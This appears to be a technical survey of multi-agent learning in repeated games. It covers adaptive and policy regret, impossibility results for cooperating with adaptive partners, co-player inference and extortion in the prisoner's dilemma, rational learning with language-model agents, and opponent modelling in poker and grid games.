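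3. Use a standard bandit algorithm to decide which sequence to play next, so that our player gradually settles on the most profitable one.

If $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the most that our player could expect to earn in $T$ rounds if it knew the rule, this method earns at least

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT}-O\big(\sqrt{|F|\,m\,T}+m\big)$$

in expectation. With ten candidate rules, a memory of five rounds and a million rounds of play, the square root comes to about 7,100, or 0.007 per round before constants.

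Our player loses up to half of the optimum because it counts on earning something only in every other block of $m$ rounds. The guarantee can therefore be lower than an honest strategy's earnings. If the optimum is 0.8 per round and the opponent responds well to a fixed mix that earns 0.5, the method guarantees only about 0.4. Ahmadi and colleagues found that deception was worth little on average in games with random, independent payoffs for the two players, and much more in random zero-sum games. Their tests used an opponent with a known rule and unlimited memory, so they don't measure how well the method for unknown rules works.

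The proof also requires that our player's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that there is a blank action that gives both players 0. Playing the blank action $m$ times resets the opponent to its initial state. Because of this reset and the opponent's limited memory, a failed experiment affects the opponent's play for at most $m$ further rounds. An opponent that remembered everything could punish an early experiment for the rest of the game, and the next section shows how much harm such punishment can do even when the other player is a potential partner.

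## Why no method can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner

An unforgiving partner can ruin our player's chances of doing well even if both want the same thing. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proved that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game. This is true even if each partner would cooperate with some simple fixed strategy.

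In the slides for their talk, Loftin and Oliehoek use a game with these shared payoffs:

| Our player's action | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose there are two possible partners. One starts with action 1 and the other with action 2, and each repeats its action as long as our player matches it. After a single mismatch, the partner plays safe for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy.

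If our player knew which partner it had, it would earn 2 per round. But it has to choose its first action before seeing anything, and a wrong guess leaves it with 1 per round forever. If it starts with action 1 with probability $p$, its expected long-run average is $1+p$ with the first partner and $2-p$ with the second. It can therefore guarantee at most 1.5, by tossing a coin ($p = 1/2$).

### Ordinary regret and adaptive regret

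Ordinary regret includes almost none of this loss. Suppose our player starts with action 1 and its partner wanted action 2. The partner then plays action 2 once and the safe action in every later round. Against that fixed sequence, repeating action 2 would have earned our player 2 more in the first round and nothing extra later, so its total regret is 2, even after a million rounds. But if our player had repeated action 2, the partner would never have switched to the safe action, and our player would have earned about a million more.

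Adaptive regret measures this second difference. Let $U(\pi,\rho)$ be the long-run average payoff of strategy $\pi$ with a partner who follows strategy $\rho$. The adaptive regret of $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\rho)-U(\pi,\rho).$$

Here $\rho$ is a rule for responding to the history of play, so the partner's actions change when $\pi'$ replaces $\pi$, whereas ordinary regret holds those actions fixed.

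Ordinary regret can also be high even when cooperation succeeds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last action (tit-for-tat) each earn 0.6 per round. But their ordinary regret is high, because defecting looks profitable against a record of constant cooperation. Two players who minimise ordinary regret end up with 0.2 each.

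### Partners who forgive

A grim trigger is an extreme case, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners with whom our player can recover from a mistake. If the partner is flexible, our player can recover within a limited time, whatever happened before. Recovery is also always possible with an open-ended partner, but it may take longer after some histories than others.

Fictitious play, in which the partner best-responds to the past frequencies of our player's actions, is open-ended but not flexible. Suppose both players get 2 if they both choose action 1, 1 if they both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. The partner prefers action 1 once our player has chosen it in more than a third of all rounds. If our player has chosen action 2 for 1,000 rounds, it needs about 500 rounds of action 1 before the partner switches, and after a million rounds of action 2 it needs about 500,000. Our player's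 long-run average payoff is 2 in either case, but no fixed waiting time is enough for every history. A definition of forgiveness that required flexibility would therefore exclude fictitious play, one of the most familiar learning rules.

### The theorem and the idea of the proof

The main theorem shows that our player can fail even when recovery is always possible. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then for every learning algorithm, there are partners who would have cooperated with some stationary strategy but with whom the algorithm's adaptive regret gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 per round.

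Loftin and Oliehoek deal separately with algorithms that eventually stop exploring, those that never stop, and those that might do either. A simplified version of the argument uses a game that gives both players a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The partner chooses its action by coin toss in every round until it sees a particular behaviour. Until then, our player receives 0.5 per round on average whatever it does, and the partner's actions give no information about which behaviour it is waiting for.

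Suppose the algorithm tries both actions for a while and then settles on action 1. Its partner might switch to action 2 only after the algorithm has played action 2 for more rounds in a row than it will ever try, say 1,000. The partner then keeps playing action 2 for as long as the algorithm does. The algorithm earns 0.5 per round, while repeating action 2 would have earned 1 per round in the long run. This partner is still flexible, because 1,000 consecutive rounds of action 2 at any stage will get it to play action 2.

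An algorithm that never stops exploring can discover what this partner wants by testing each action for longer and longer. But if it tests each action for 10 rounds, then 20, then 40, another partner could require 11 rounds of action 2 the first time, 21 the second and 41 the third, so the algorithm always stops one round too soon. This partner is still open-ended, because any player who keeps repeating action 2 will gain its cooperation. If the algorithm randomises the length of its tests, the partner can require runs so long that the algorithm has less than a 1% chance of ever completing one.

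The general case includes algorithms that settle on action 1 in half of games and on action 2 in the other half. A partner that waits for one of these actions only holds such an algorithm to an average of 0.75. The partner can lower that average by waiting for a particular mix, such as action 2 in 99.5% of rounds. Infinitely many mixes are close to 100%, and the algorithm can settle on only one of them in any one game, so it must almost never settle on some of them. If the partner waits for one of those, the algorithm earns barely more than 0.5, when the right mix would have earned nearly 1.

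In this game, our player can get 0.5 by tossing a coin and ignoring its partner. No learning algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than that with every open-ended partner.

### How far the result reaches

The proof constructs a partner for a given algorithm, so it doesn't show that any single partner makes every algorithm fail. In the matching game, each partner is easy to cooperate with for anyone who knows what it is waiting for. An algorithm could fail with the partner built for it and still do well with the partners it actually meets. In the general case, the partner may also have to distinguish a very long test from a final choice. No program can always do this, so some of these partners may be impossible to run on a computer.

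The partner also need not pursue any goal. In the matching game it shares our player's payoff, yet if our player repeated action 1 for a million rounds, it would keep tossing coins and earn an average of 0.5 per round when it could have earned 1. A person or a well-designed program would be unlikely to behave like this. By contrast, the learner in the earlier impossibility result about steering a learner with unknown payoffs had no regret.

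Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally. One possibility is computational rationality, where the partner does as well as its limited computing power allows. Another is a cognitive hierarchy, where the partner reasons only a few steps ahead about what others will do.

### Partners who are rational and can cooperate with each other

In their first follow-up, *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek use two different conditions, consistency and compatibility. An agent is consistent if it has low ordinary regret whatever its partner does. Two agents are compatible if together they do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents. A group is socially intelligent if all its members are consistent and every pair is compatible. Such groups exist because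 agents can follow an agreed convention while their regret stays low, and switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if their regret rises too far.

Consistency rules out the coin-tossing partners. It is even enough to solve the problem when both players have the same payoffs and know them, because our player can repeat its part of the best outcome and a partner with low regret has to play its part too. Loftin and colleagues say in a footnote that cooperating with every consistent agent is known to be impossible in general, and they cite the 2022 theorem. The matching-game argument doesn't prove this, because its partners aren't consistent.

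Private payoffs make cooperation harder, because our player doesn't know which outcome to aim for. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows that the two conditions are not enough for a newcomer when payoffs are private. Members of a group might tell each other their preferences through a secret handshake in the opening rounds, and stop trying to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. With two actions per player and a ten-round handshake, there are about a million possible openings. A newcomer who has seen half of them in recordings of the group would still fail about half the time.

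The newcomer can use such recordings as follows:

1. Imitate a member of the group for the opening rounds, until the two players have started to cooperate.
2. From the play so far, calculate a strategy to which the partner's best response would leave the partner at least as well off.
3. Repeat that strategy for the rest of the game.

The method needs both compatibility, which means that the opening leads to an outcome worth preserving, and consistency, which means that the partner will respond well to the repeated strategy. Without consistency, a single copying error could set off a grim trigger, so the newcomer would have to imitate the group perfectly throughout. The amount of data the method needs grows exponentially with the length of the opening, not the length of the game. With two actions, each extra round of opening still multiplies the bound on that amount by at least four.

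*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same model to AI assistants that work with someone for weeks. In its hypothetical example, an assistant keeps allocating work unfairly, and the team stops telling it about personal constraints. Recordings of people working together might never include this reaction, so an assistant trained to imitate those people wouldn't know how to respond to it.

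### Partners who forget

Our player can also succeed if its mistakes eventually stop affecting the partner. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret, which compares our player's reward with the reward the best fixed policy would have received, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy. If the opponent remembers everything, the average regret per episode may never shrink. The proof uses an opponent that remembers what our player did in the first episode.

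Limiting the opponent's memory to recent episodes isn't enough, because the opponent could still respond completely differently to every policy, and our player might have to try them all. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent's rule stays the same and that it responds similarly to similar policies. Total regret over $T$ episodes then grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtains the same rate when our player sees only part of the state and proves that no algorithm can improve on it. The paper also extends the guarantee to opponents whose memory fades gradually.

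A partner that remembers its own actions as well as the other player's needs only one round of memory to play a grim trigger, because it can play safe whenever it played safe last time. Liu and colleagues point out that players can use their actions this way to carry information forward indefinitely. In one of their guarantees, they prevent this by assuming that everyone has limited memory and makes some random moves. The guarantee covers a tit-for-tat partner that occasionally acts at random, provided the partner's rule changes only slowly, but it doesn't cover a grim-trigger partner.

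### Selecting a strategy while the opponent adapts

Lyu and Xu (2026) give our player an easier task in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*. The player tries out strategies in practice games, then either selects one for the next game or abstains. The opponent watches the practice games and may repair the weaknesses that our player finds. A selection is correct if the strategy's chance of winning the next game is at least a target $q$. The probability of an incorrect selection must be at most $\epsilon$.

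Since our player may abstain, it no longer has to succeed with every opponent. It must make a correct selection with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ only if some strategy's chance of winning starts at least $\Delta$ above the target and no strategy's chance falls by more than $\lambda$ per game. Lyu and Xu also assume that once a strategy's chance drops below the target, it doesn't rise above the target again while our player keeps using that strategy.

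Our player can't simply stop when the results look good enough. The opponent sees the same results, so it can work out when our player will stop and repair the weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that the stopping time has to depend on private randomness. Their method for a single strategy, SPAR, works like this:

1. Secretly draw a threshold between 0 and 1.
2. After each practice game, update a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the results fit a win rate slightly above the target than the target itself.
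3. Whenever the ratio exceeds a fixed cap, reduce it to the cap and add the excess to a running total.
4. Select the strategy once the total reaches the threshold. Abstain if the practice games run out first.

The total rises by at most $\epsilon$ per game, so the opponent has little chance of guessing the moment at which our player stops. If the opponent repairs its weakness earlier, our player's losses push the ratio below the cap and the total tends to stop growing. The number of practice games needed is of order

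$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\epsilon\,\Delta^2},$$

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The strategy's advantage must also last about that long, which means that $\Delta/\lambda$ must be of the same order. For $q=0.6$ and $\Delta=\epsilon=0.05$, the formula gives 1,920 games before constants. If our player knew that the opponent never adapted, $\log(1/\epsilon)$ would replace $1/\epsilon$ and the figure would be about 290.

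When our player has several strategies to choose from, it first tests each one briefly and runs SPAR only on the first that passes. In simulations with slowly adapting opponents and up to 250,000 practice games, this method selected correctly in 94.5% to 97.1% of runs. Lyu and Xu also tested it at rock-paper-scissors against a bot that learns a player's habits, starting from the bot's records of 21 real matches. With a target of 55% and 80 practice rounds, the method selected correctly in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for a standard likelihood-ratio test. With 200 practice rounds, its success rate fell to 1.6%, because the first test lasted 32 rounds instead of 2 and gave the bot more time to learn.

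## Inferring a co-player's strategy from the history of play

No algorithm can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, but an agent can prepare for a range of co-players and work out during the game which kind it is facing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to do this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks adapt in context, meaning they change their behaviour during a game in response to earlier moves while their weights stay the same. Pairs of networks learned to cooperate without a built-in model of how their partner learns.

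### Why earlier methods needed to know how the co-player learns

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent improves its policy against whatever its co-player is doing, and takes no account of how its own behaviour will affect what the co-player learns. Two such agents often end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Learning-aware agents try to influence each other's learning. The first well-known method of this kind was LOLA, short for *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two policies' parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected returns, LOLA has player 1 maximise

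$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

The second argument is the co-player's policy after its next gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$. Player 1 therefore looks for a policy that will lead the co-player to learn something useful to player 1. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that this requires an explicit model of the co-player. The model must contain the right learning rule, and it is wrong whenever the co-player also uses LOLA, because the formula treats the co-player as an ordinary learner.

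M-FOS (2022) avoids an explicit model of the co-player by treating many of the co-player's updates as one long game and learning by trial and error what earns reward over the whole game. But the co-player has to learn quickly while the agent shaping it learns slowly, so someone has to assign the two roles in advance.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a simpler method called Advantage Alignment, which adds one term to an agent's usual learning signal. If recent play went better than expected for the agent, the term favours actions that help a co-player, and if it went worse, the term favours actions that hurt the co-player. The method's derivation still assumes that the agent can influence co-players through the values they assign to their actions.

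### The game and the training pool

Weis and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Each game lasts 100 rounds.

A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent which kind of co-player it has, so it must infer this from the moves.

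The researchers tried two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method in which each agent maximises its own return and treats everyone else as part of the environment. The other algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is their own. It first trains a network to predict how games between random fixed strategies unfold, using 200,000 such games, and then repeats these steps 30 times:

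1. For each action available in the current round, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, and average the total reward to get an estimated value $\hat Q$.
2. Choose each action $a$ with probability proportional to $p(a)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(a)}$, where $p(a)$ is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do.
3. Play 20,000 games in this way, add them to the data, and retrain the network from scratch.

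With $\beta=0.01$, a simulated total that is 10 higher raises an action's odds by only about 10%, so the policy improves gradually. The network predicts the agent's own moves as well as the co-player's, so after each retraining it predicts the improved policy.

Under both algorithms, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the set-up at a time. In one variant, they told the agent at the start of each game that it was facing another learner, or gave it the five probabilities of its fixed co-player. In the other, they dropped the fixed strategies, so the agents only ever met each other. Both variants ended in mutual defection under both algorithms. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to work out whom they were playing.

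### From best responses to extortion to cooperation

To find out why this happens, Weis and colleagues trained agents one stage at a time. They began with a PPI agent that met only fixed strategies and learned to identify each one within a game and switch to the best response, which is often to defect. If a co-player reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now. It raises the agent's total payoff only if the co-player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. When those two chances are drawn at random, this happens one time in eight.

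They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose an extorter cooperates 75% of the time after its co-player cooperates, and never after its co-player defects. Each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 in that round and gains an average of 1.5 in the next. The co-player's best response is to cooperate in every round, which earns it 0.5 per round and the extorter 1.25. An agent that always plays its best response will therefore accept the unfair split.

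The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 earned through mutual cooperation. With A2C in both roles, the extorter earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues don't know whether the A2C extorter was more skilful or its victim easier to exploit. The extorter's play followed an irregular pattern, which suggests it had found weaknesses specific to that victim rather than a general method of extortion.

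Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. If both follow the 75% rule above, cooperation soon dies out, because every defection provokes another, and both earn nothing in the long run. Either player would earn 0.5 per round if it always cooperated, so learning pushes both towards cooperating more. In the experiment, each agent's attempts at extortion first made the other more cooperative within a game, and the weight updates then made the change permanent. This worked reliably for PPI. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into defection.

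In the mixed pool, the same agent fills both roles that M-FOS keeps separate. It adapts quickly within a game, which makes it open to influence, and its weights change slowly over many games, which lets it learn to influence others. Playing against fixed strategies keeps it adaptable, because an agent that stopped responding to its co-player would do badly in half of its games.

### What one small game leaves open

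The experiments used two players with two actions each, and both could see every move. The fixed co-players remembered only one round, and the learning agents in each experiment all used the same algorithm. The results don't show how an A2C agent would perform when paired with a PPI agent, or how either would perform when paired with a person.

The length of the game may also matter. If players know a game will last 100 rounds, defecting in the last round is always better. Cooperating in round 99 then can't earn future cooperation, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a larger network might learn to count the rounds.

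Weis and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could carry over to large language models, which also adapt in context and train on varied behaviour. Existing models don't all respond to a longer history in the same way. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first, and varied how many past rounds they could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one round and 25% of the time when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, however many rounds they saw. These results show that access to the history of play doesn't by itself make a model cooperate, but they don't count against the mechanism, because none of the models had trained in a pool like the one Weis and colleagues built.

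### Rational learning

In a much older theory from economics, players hold explicit beliefs about their co-players, unlike the agents trained by Weis and colleagues. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who start with a probability for each strategy the co-player might be using, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always play the best response to their current beliefs. If no player starts out certain that something won't happen when it could (the "grain of truth" condition), the players' predictions eventually become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

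Predictions can become accurate while everyone is still learning because each learner's strategy is fixed from the start, even though the actions it produces keep changing. A strategy in a repeated game is a complete rule for responding to any history, and a learner's initial beliefs, its way of updating them and its way of choosing actions together make up one such rule.

It is hard to ensure that a player's hypotheses include its co-player's actual strategy. Suppose a player believes that its co-player chooses action 1 with some unknown but constant probability, while the co-player actually alternates between actions 1 and 2. After a thousand rounds, the player still gives each action a 50% chance, although the next one is completely predictable. When both players assume constant probabilities, neither considers the other's real strategy, because each chooses its actions based on what has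 happened so far.

Adding more hypotheses doesn't easily solve this. A player who takes the co-player's learning into account needs hypotheses about the co-player's beliefs, which are partly about the player's own beliefs, and so on. The best response to a richer set of hypotheses also tends to be more complicated, so the co-player may again not have considered it. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, under broad conditions, players can't both learn to predict each other and respond optimally after every possible history. In 2022 Thomas Norman showed that they can often do both if they only need to do so for the histories that actually occur. Exceptions include matching pennies, where a player whose next action is predictable does worse than one who randomises.

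*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the most general form of the problem. An agent that considers every computable world is not itself computable, so its hypotheses don't include worlds that contain another such agent. The solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With this oracle, agents can have hypotheses that include each other and themselves. Nobody can build one, but the theory inspired PPI, whose network also predicts the agent and its co-player together.

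Weis and colleagues analyse the equilibria of PPI. They define a predictive equilibrium as one in which each agent's network predicts the games as well as it can, given that its predictions also affect how the agent plays. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists if agents can randomise over networks, or if the definition requires only that no small change to a network would improve its predictions. The proofs do not show that training will reach an equilibrium, or that the agents will cooperate there.

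### Language models that sample a hypothesis

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts rational learning to language models. Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best response to everything they believe. A language model picks its output partly at random, and Kang argues that it behaves more like someone who draws one hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. In his version, called posterior-sampling best response, an agent does the following:

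1. Draw one strategy for the co-player, with probabilities given by the agent's current beliefs.
2. Find the best way to play the rest of the game against that strategy.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss from relying on one draw instead of all of the agent's beliefs is at most the probability that two independent draws would disagree. If an agent assigns 90% probability to one strategy and the remaining 10% to another, two draws disagree 18% of the time, so its expected loss is at most 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

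Kang's main theorem is about players who eventually come close to best-responding to their beliefs and who learn to predict the course of play. With probability 1, there is a round after which play always stays close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Agents who sample hypotheses satisfy the theorem under these conditions:

- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the co-player's real one.
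- The agent's beliefs eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response from the real one.
- The agent carries out the plan it selects.
- The game is not one of Norman's exceptions.

The theorem also covers agents who don't know their own payoffs and see only a noisy private reward after each round. The agent keeps a second list, of possible payoff tables, and draws one table along with each strategy. If 5% of its beliefs about the co-player and 5% of its beliefs about payoffs are wrong in ways that matter, Kang's bound limits its loss to at most 0.3 per round. The agent keeps no list of the other players' payoffs because it only needs to predict what those players will do.

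The first condition brings back the difficulty Nachbar identified. If the co-player also samples hypotheses, its strategy is the whole procedure of sampling and responding, including its own list of hypotheses. The agent's list has to contain that whole procedure. The lists in Kang's experiments contain simple rules, such as cooperating until the other player defects and then retaliating for three rounds. A co-player that settles on one of these rules early will look as if it had followed the rule all along. The theorem gives no reason why a co-player would settle on one, and no estimate of how many rounds that would take.

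Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a language model with open weights. They played a prisoner's dilemma and four other games:

- In battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.
- In the promotion game, two shops do best by taking turns to hold sales.
- In the Samaritan game, a recipient of help may stop making an effort.
- In the lemons game, a seller may pass off poor goods on a buyer.

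Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Kang compared three ways of using the model. The model could choose an action directly, predict the co-player's next action and then respond to it, or name a likely strategy for the co-player. In the last case, a program simulated different plans against that strategy and chose the one that did best.

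With known payoffs, almost every match ended in play consistent with some equilibrium, whichever method the agents used. The exception was the lemons game, where choosing directly never did. But this measure counts mutual defection as a success. Kang then described a cooperative arrangement in the prompt and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The table shows how often the agents followed the arrangement in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 matches:

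| Game | Payoffs known: direct | Payoffs known: predict, then act | Payoffs known: sampling | Payoffs unknown: direct | Payoffs unknown: predict, then act | Payoffs unknown: sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
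| Samaritan | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The gap between sampling and the other methods is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the theory. An agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round. But an agent that evaluates whole plans can see that defecting will provoke retaliation.

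Kang concludes that ordinary reasoning models can reach stable outcomes without special training, but the experiments support a narrower claim. The sampling agent had a program to simulate and compare plans, so its results show what the model and the program can do together. In the direct condition, Kang switched off the model's usual reasoning, so no agent used that reasoning freely to choose its moves. The prompt also described what the agents should expect from each other, which left them little to infer. The results with unknown payoffs are more impressive because those agents had to learn something from play, although the true payoff table was always on their list.

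By contrast, Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate without anyone describing cooperation to them, but only after training on a very large number of games.

If a co-player has explicit beliefs, an agent might also try to change them. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the idea behind LOLA to beliefs instead of policies. The agent calculates how its actions will shift a Bayesian co-player's beliefs over the next few steps, then reveals or hides its intentions depending on which would bring it more reward. The method improved play in small controlled games. In richer games with secret roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent could estimate the value of a situation.

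### When part of the game is hidden

In poker, a player who folds usually doesn't show their cards. In a negotiation, a rejection doesn't show whether the offer was worth little to the other person or they were holding out for more. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) estimate an opponent's strategy from such incomplete records. Their learner knows the rules and its own payoffs but doesn't need to know anything about the opponent's payoffs. They assume that the opponent's strategy never changes.

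The learner cannot tell some strategies apart because they give the same probability to everything it could observe, however it plays. Nguyen and colleagues call these strategies observationally equivalent. This ambiguity is harmless because the learner observes its own payoff, so any way of playing earns it the same against all of them. The ambiguity about rewards in earlier sections was more serious because two rewards that fit the same record could imply different behaviour with a new co-player.

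Their first method, SLME, starts from a library of typical strategies and estimates how often the opponent uses each. Suppose the library has an aggressive style that raises 90% of the time and a cautious one that raises 10% of the time. The opponent picks between them by coin toss before every hand, and raises in 52 of 100 hands. An older Bayesian method, which assumes that the opponent always uses the same style, calculates that the aggressive style is more than 6,000 times as likely as the cautious one. It therefore gives a probability of almost 1 to the false conclusion that the opponent always plays aggressively. SLME estimates that the opponent uses the aggressive style in 52.5% of hands, close to the true figure of 50%.

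The other method, OISR, needs no library. It estimates how the opponent acts in every situation that could have occurred in the recorded hands, and fills in hidden cards by probability:

1. For each recorded hand, use the current estimate to work out how likely each possible hidden card is. If the opponent would fold 60% of the time with a jack and 20% with a queen, and the cards are otherwise equally likely, a fold counts as 0.75 of a fold with a jack and 0.25 of a fold with a queen.
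2. Add up these fractions, plus a small constant for each action so that no probability is zero, and recalculate how often the opponent takes each action in each situation.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Both methods eventually lead the learner to a best response if it keeps exploring enough, but SLME also requires the opponent's strategy to be equivalent to some mixture from the library.

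Nguyen and colleagues tested them on Leduc poker, which has six cards and 468 decision situations per player, and on a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. They scored the learner's loss on a scale where 0 is a best response and 1 is the loss from assuming the opponent acts at random. Against opponents the library covered, SLME scored below 0.01 once it had seen as many rounds of play as the opponent had decision situations, or 468 hands in Leduc poker. Against opponents outside the library, it did no better than assuming random play, however much data it had. OISR scored between 0.02 and 0.06 against these opponents, but it needed 100 times as much data, or almost 47,000 hands of Leduc poker.

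In another test, the learner updated its estimate after every hand of Leduc poker and played the best response to it. Over 4,680 hands against opponents outside the library, OISR averaged 0.49. When the learner also made some random moves to explore, as the guarantee requires, the average rose to 1.4, so the losses from exploring outweighed the gains over that many hands.

Nguyen and colleagues leave adaptive opponents for future work. Neither method uses the order of the hands. SLME cannot distinguish an opponent that plays cautiously for 50 hands and then aggressively for 50 from one that picks a style by coin toss before each hand. A learner that trusted this estimate would prepare for a mixture of the two styles when the opponent had already given up the cautious one.

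### When modelling an opponent pays off

An agent can also ignore its opponent's habits and play an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game protects it against any opponent. Modelling the opponent is worth the risk of error only if it leads to better results than equilibrium play. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) compared the two approaches in Leduc poker in *StratFormer*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict opponents' actions from their past play and then to move away from equilibrium play when an opponent had weaknesses. They tested it on 12 fixed opponents it hadn't faced in training, and dealt the same cards to an equilibrium player for comparison.

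On average the transformer won 0.106 big blinds more per hand than the equilibrium player (a big blind is a standard betting unit), but this gain depended on opponents making large mistakes. Most of it came from a single opponent that raised far too often, against which the transformer gained 0.821, compared with an average of about 0.04 against the other 11. The transformer did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the 12, by up to 0.171, and all four were among the opponents with smaller weaknesses. Against an equilibrium opponent, it did 0.050 per hand worse than the equilibrium player did on the same cards.

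*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studies two agents that compete for food on an 11×11 grid, where each sees only the squares nearby. One type of learner has a network that predicts where the opponent is heading, as a heatmap over the grid. The other type is the same but has no heatmap. The researchers trained both against an opponent that heads for the nearest food, then tested them against that opponent, against one that picks food at random, and against a tracker that sees everything and tries to reach the learner's food first.

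The table shows how many more pieces of food the learner with the heatmap collected per game, on a map where an equal share is 3.5. These are the settings in which both types of learner trained successfully. The last column shows what happened when the researchers blanked out the heatmap after training:

| Opponent | Squares visible in each direction | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
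| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest food | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Nearest food | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random food | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random food | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predicting the opponent helped against the two that were looking for food but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the food-seekers' targets are facts about the world that the learner can't see directly, while the tracker's target depends on where the learner is going, which is information the learner already has. On another map, where the food was close together, the advantage was at most 0.23 when both types had trained successfully, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby.

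The heatmap also made training more reliable, a benefit that had little to do with prediction. With a less stable training method, the learner often failed to learn properly without the heatmap but never failed with it. Much of that advantage remained when the researchers blanked out the heatmap after training, so that part must have come from better training. The figures come from three training runs per setting, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Blanking the heatmap also gives the network an input that never occurred in training, which may explain part of the drop in performance.
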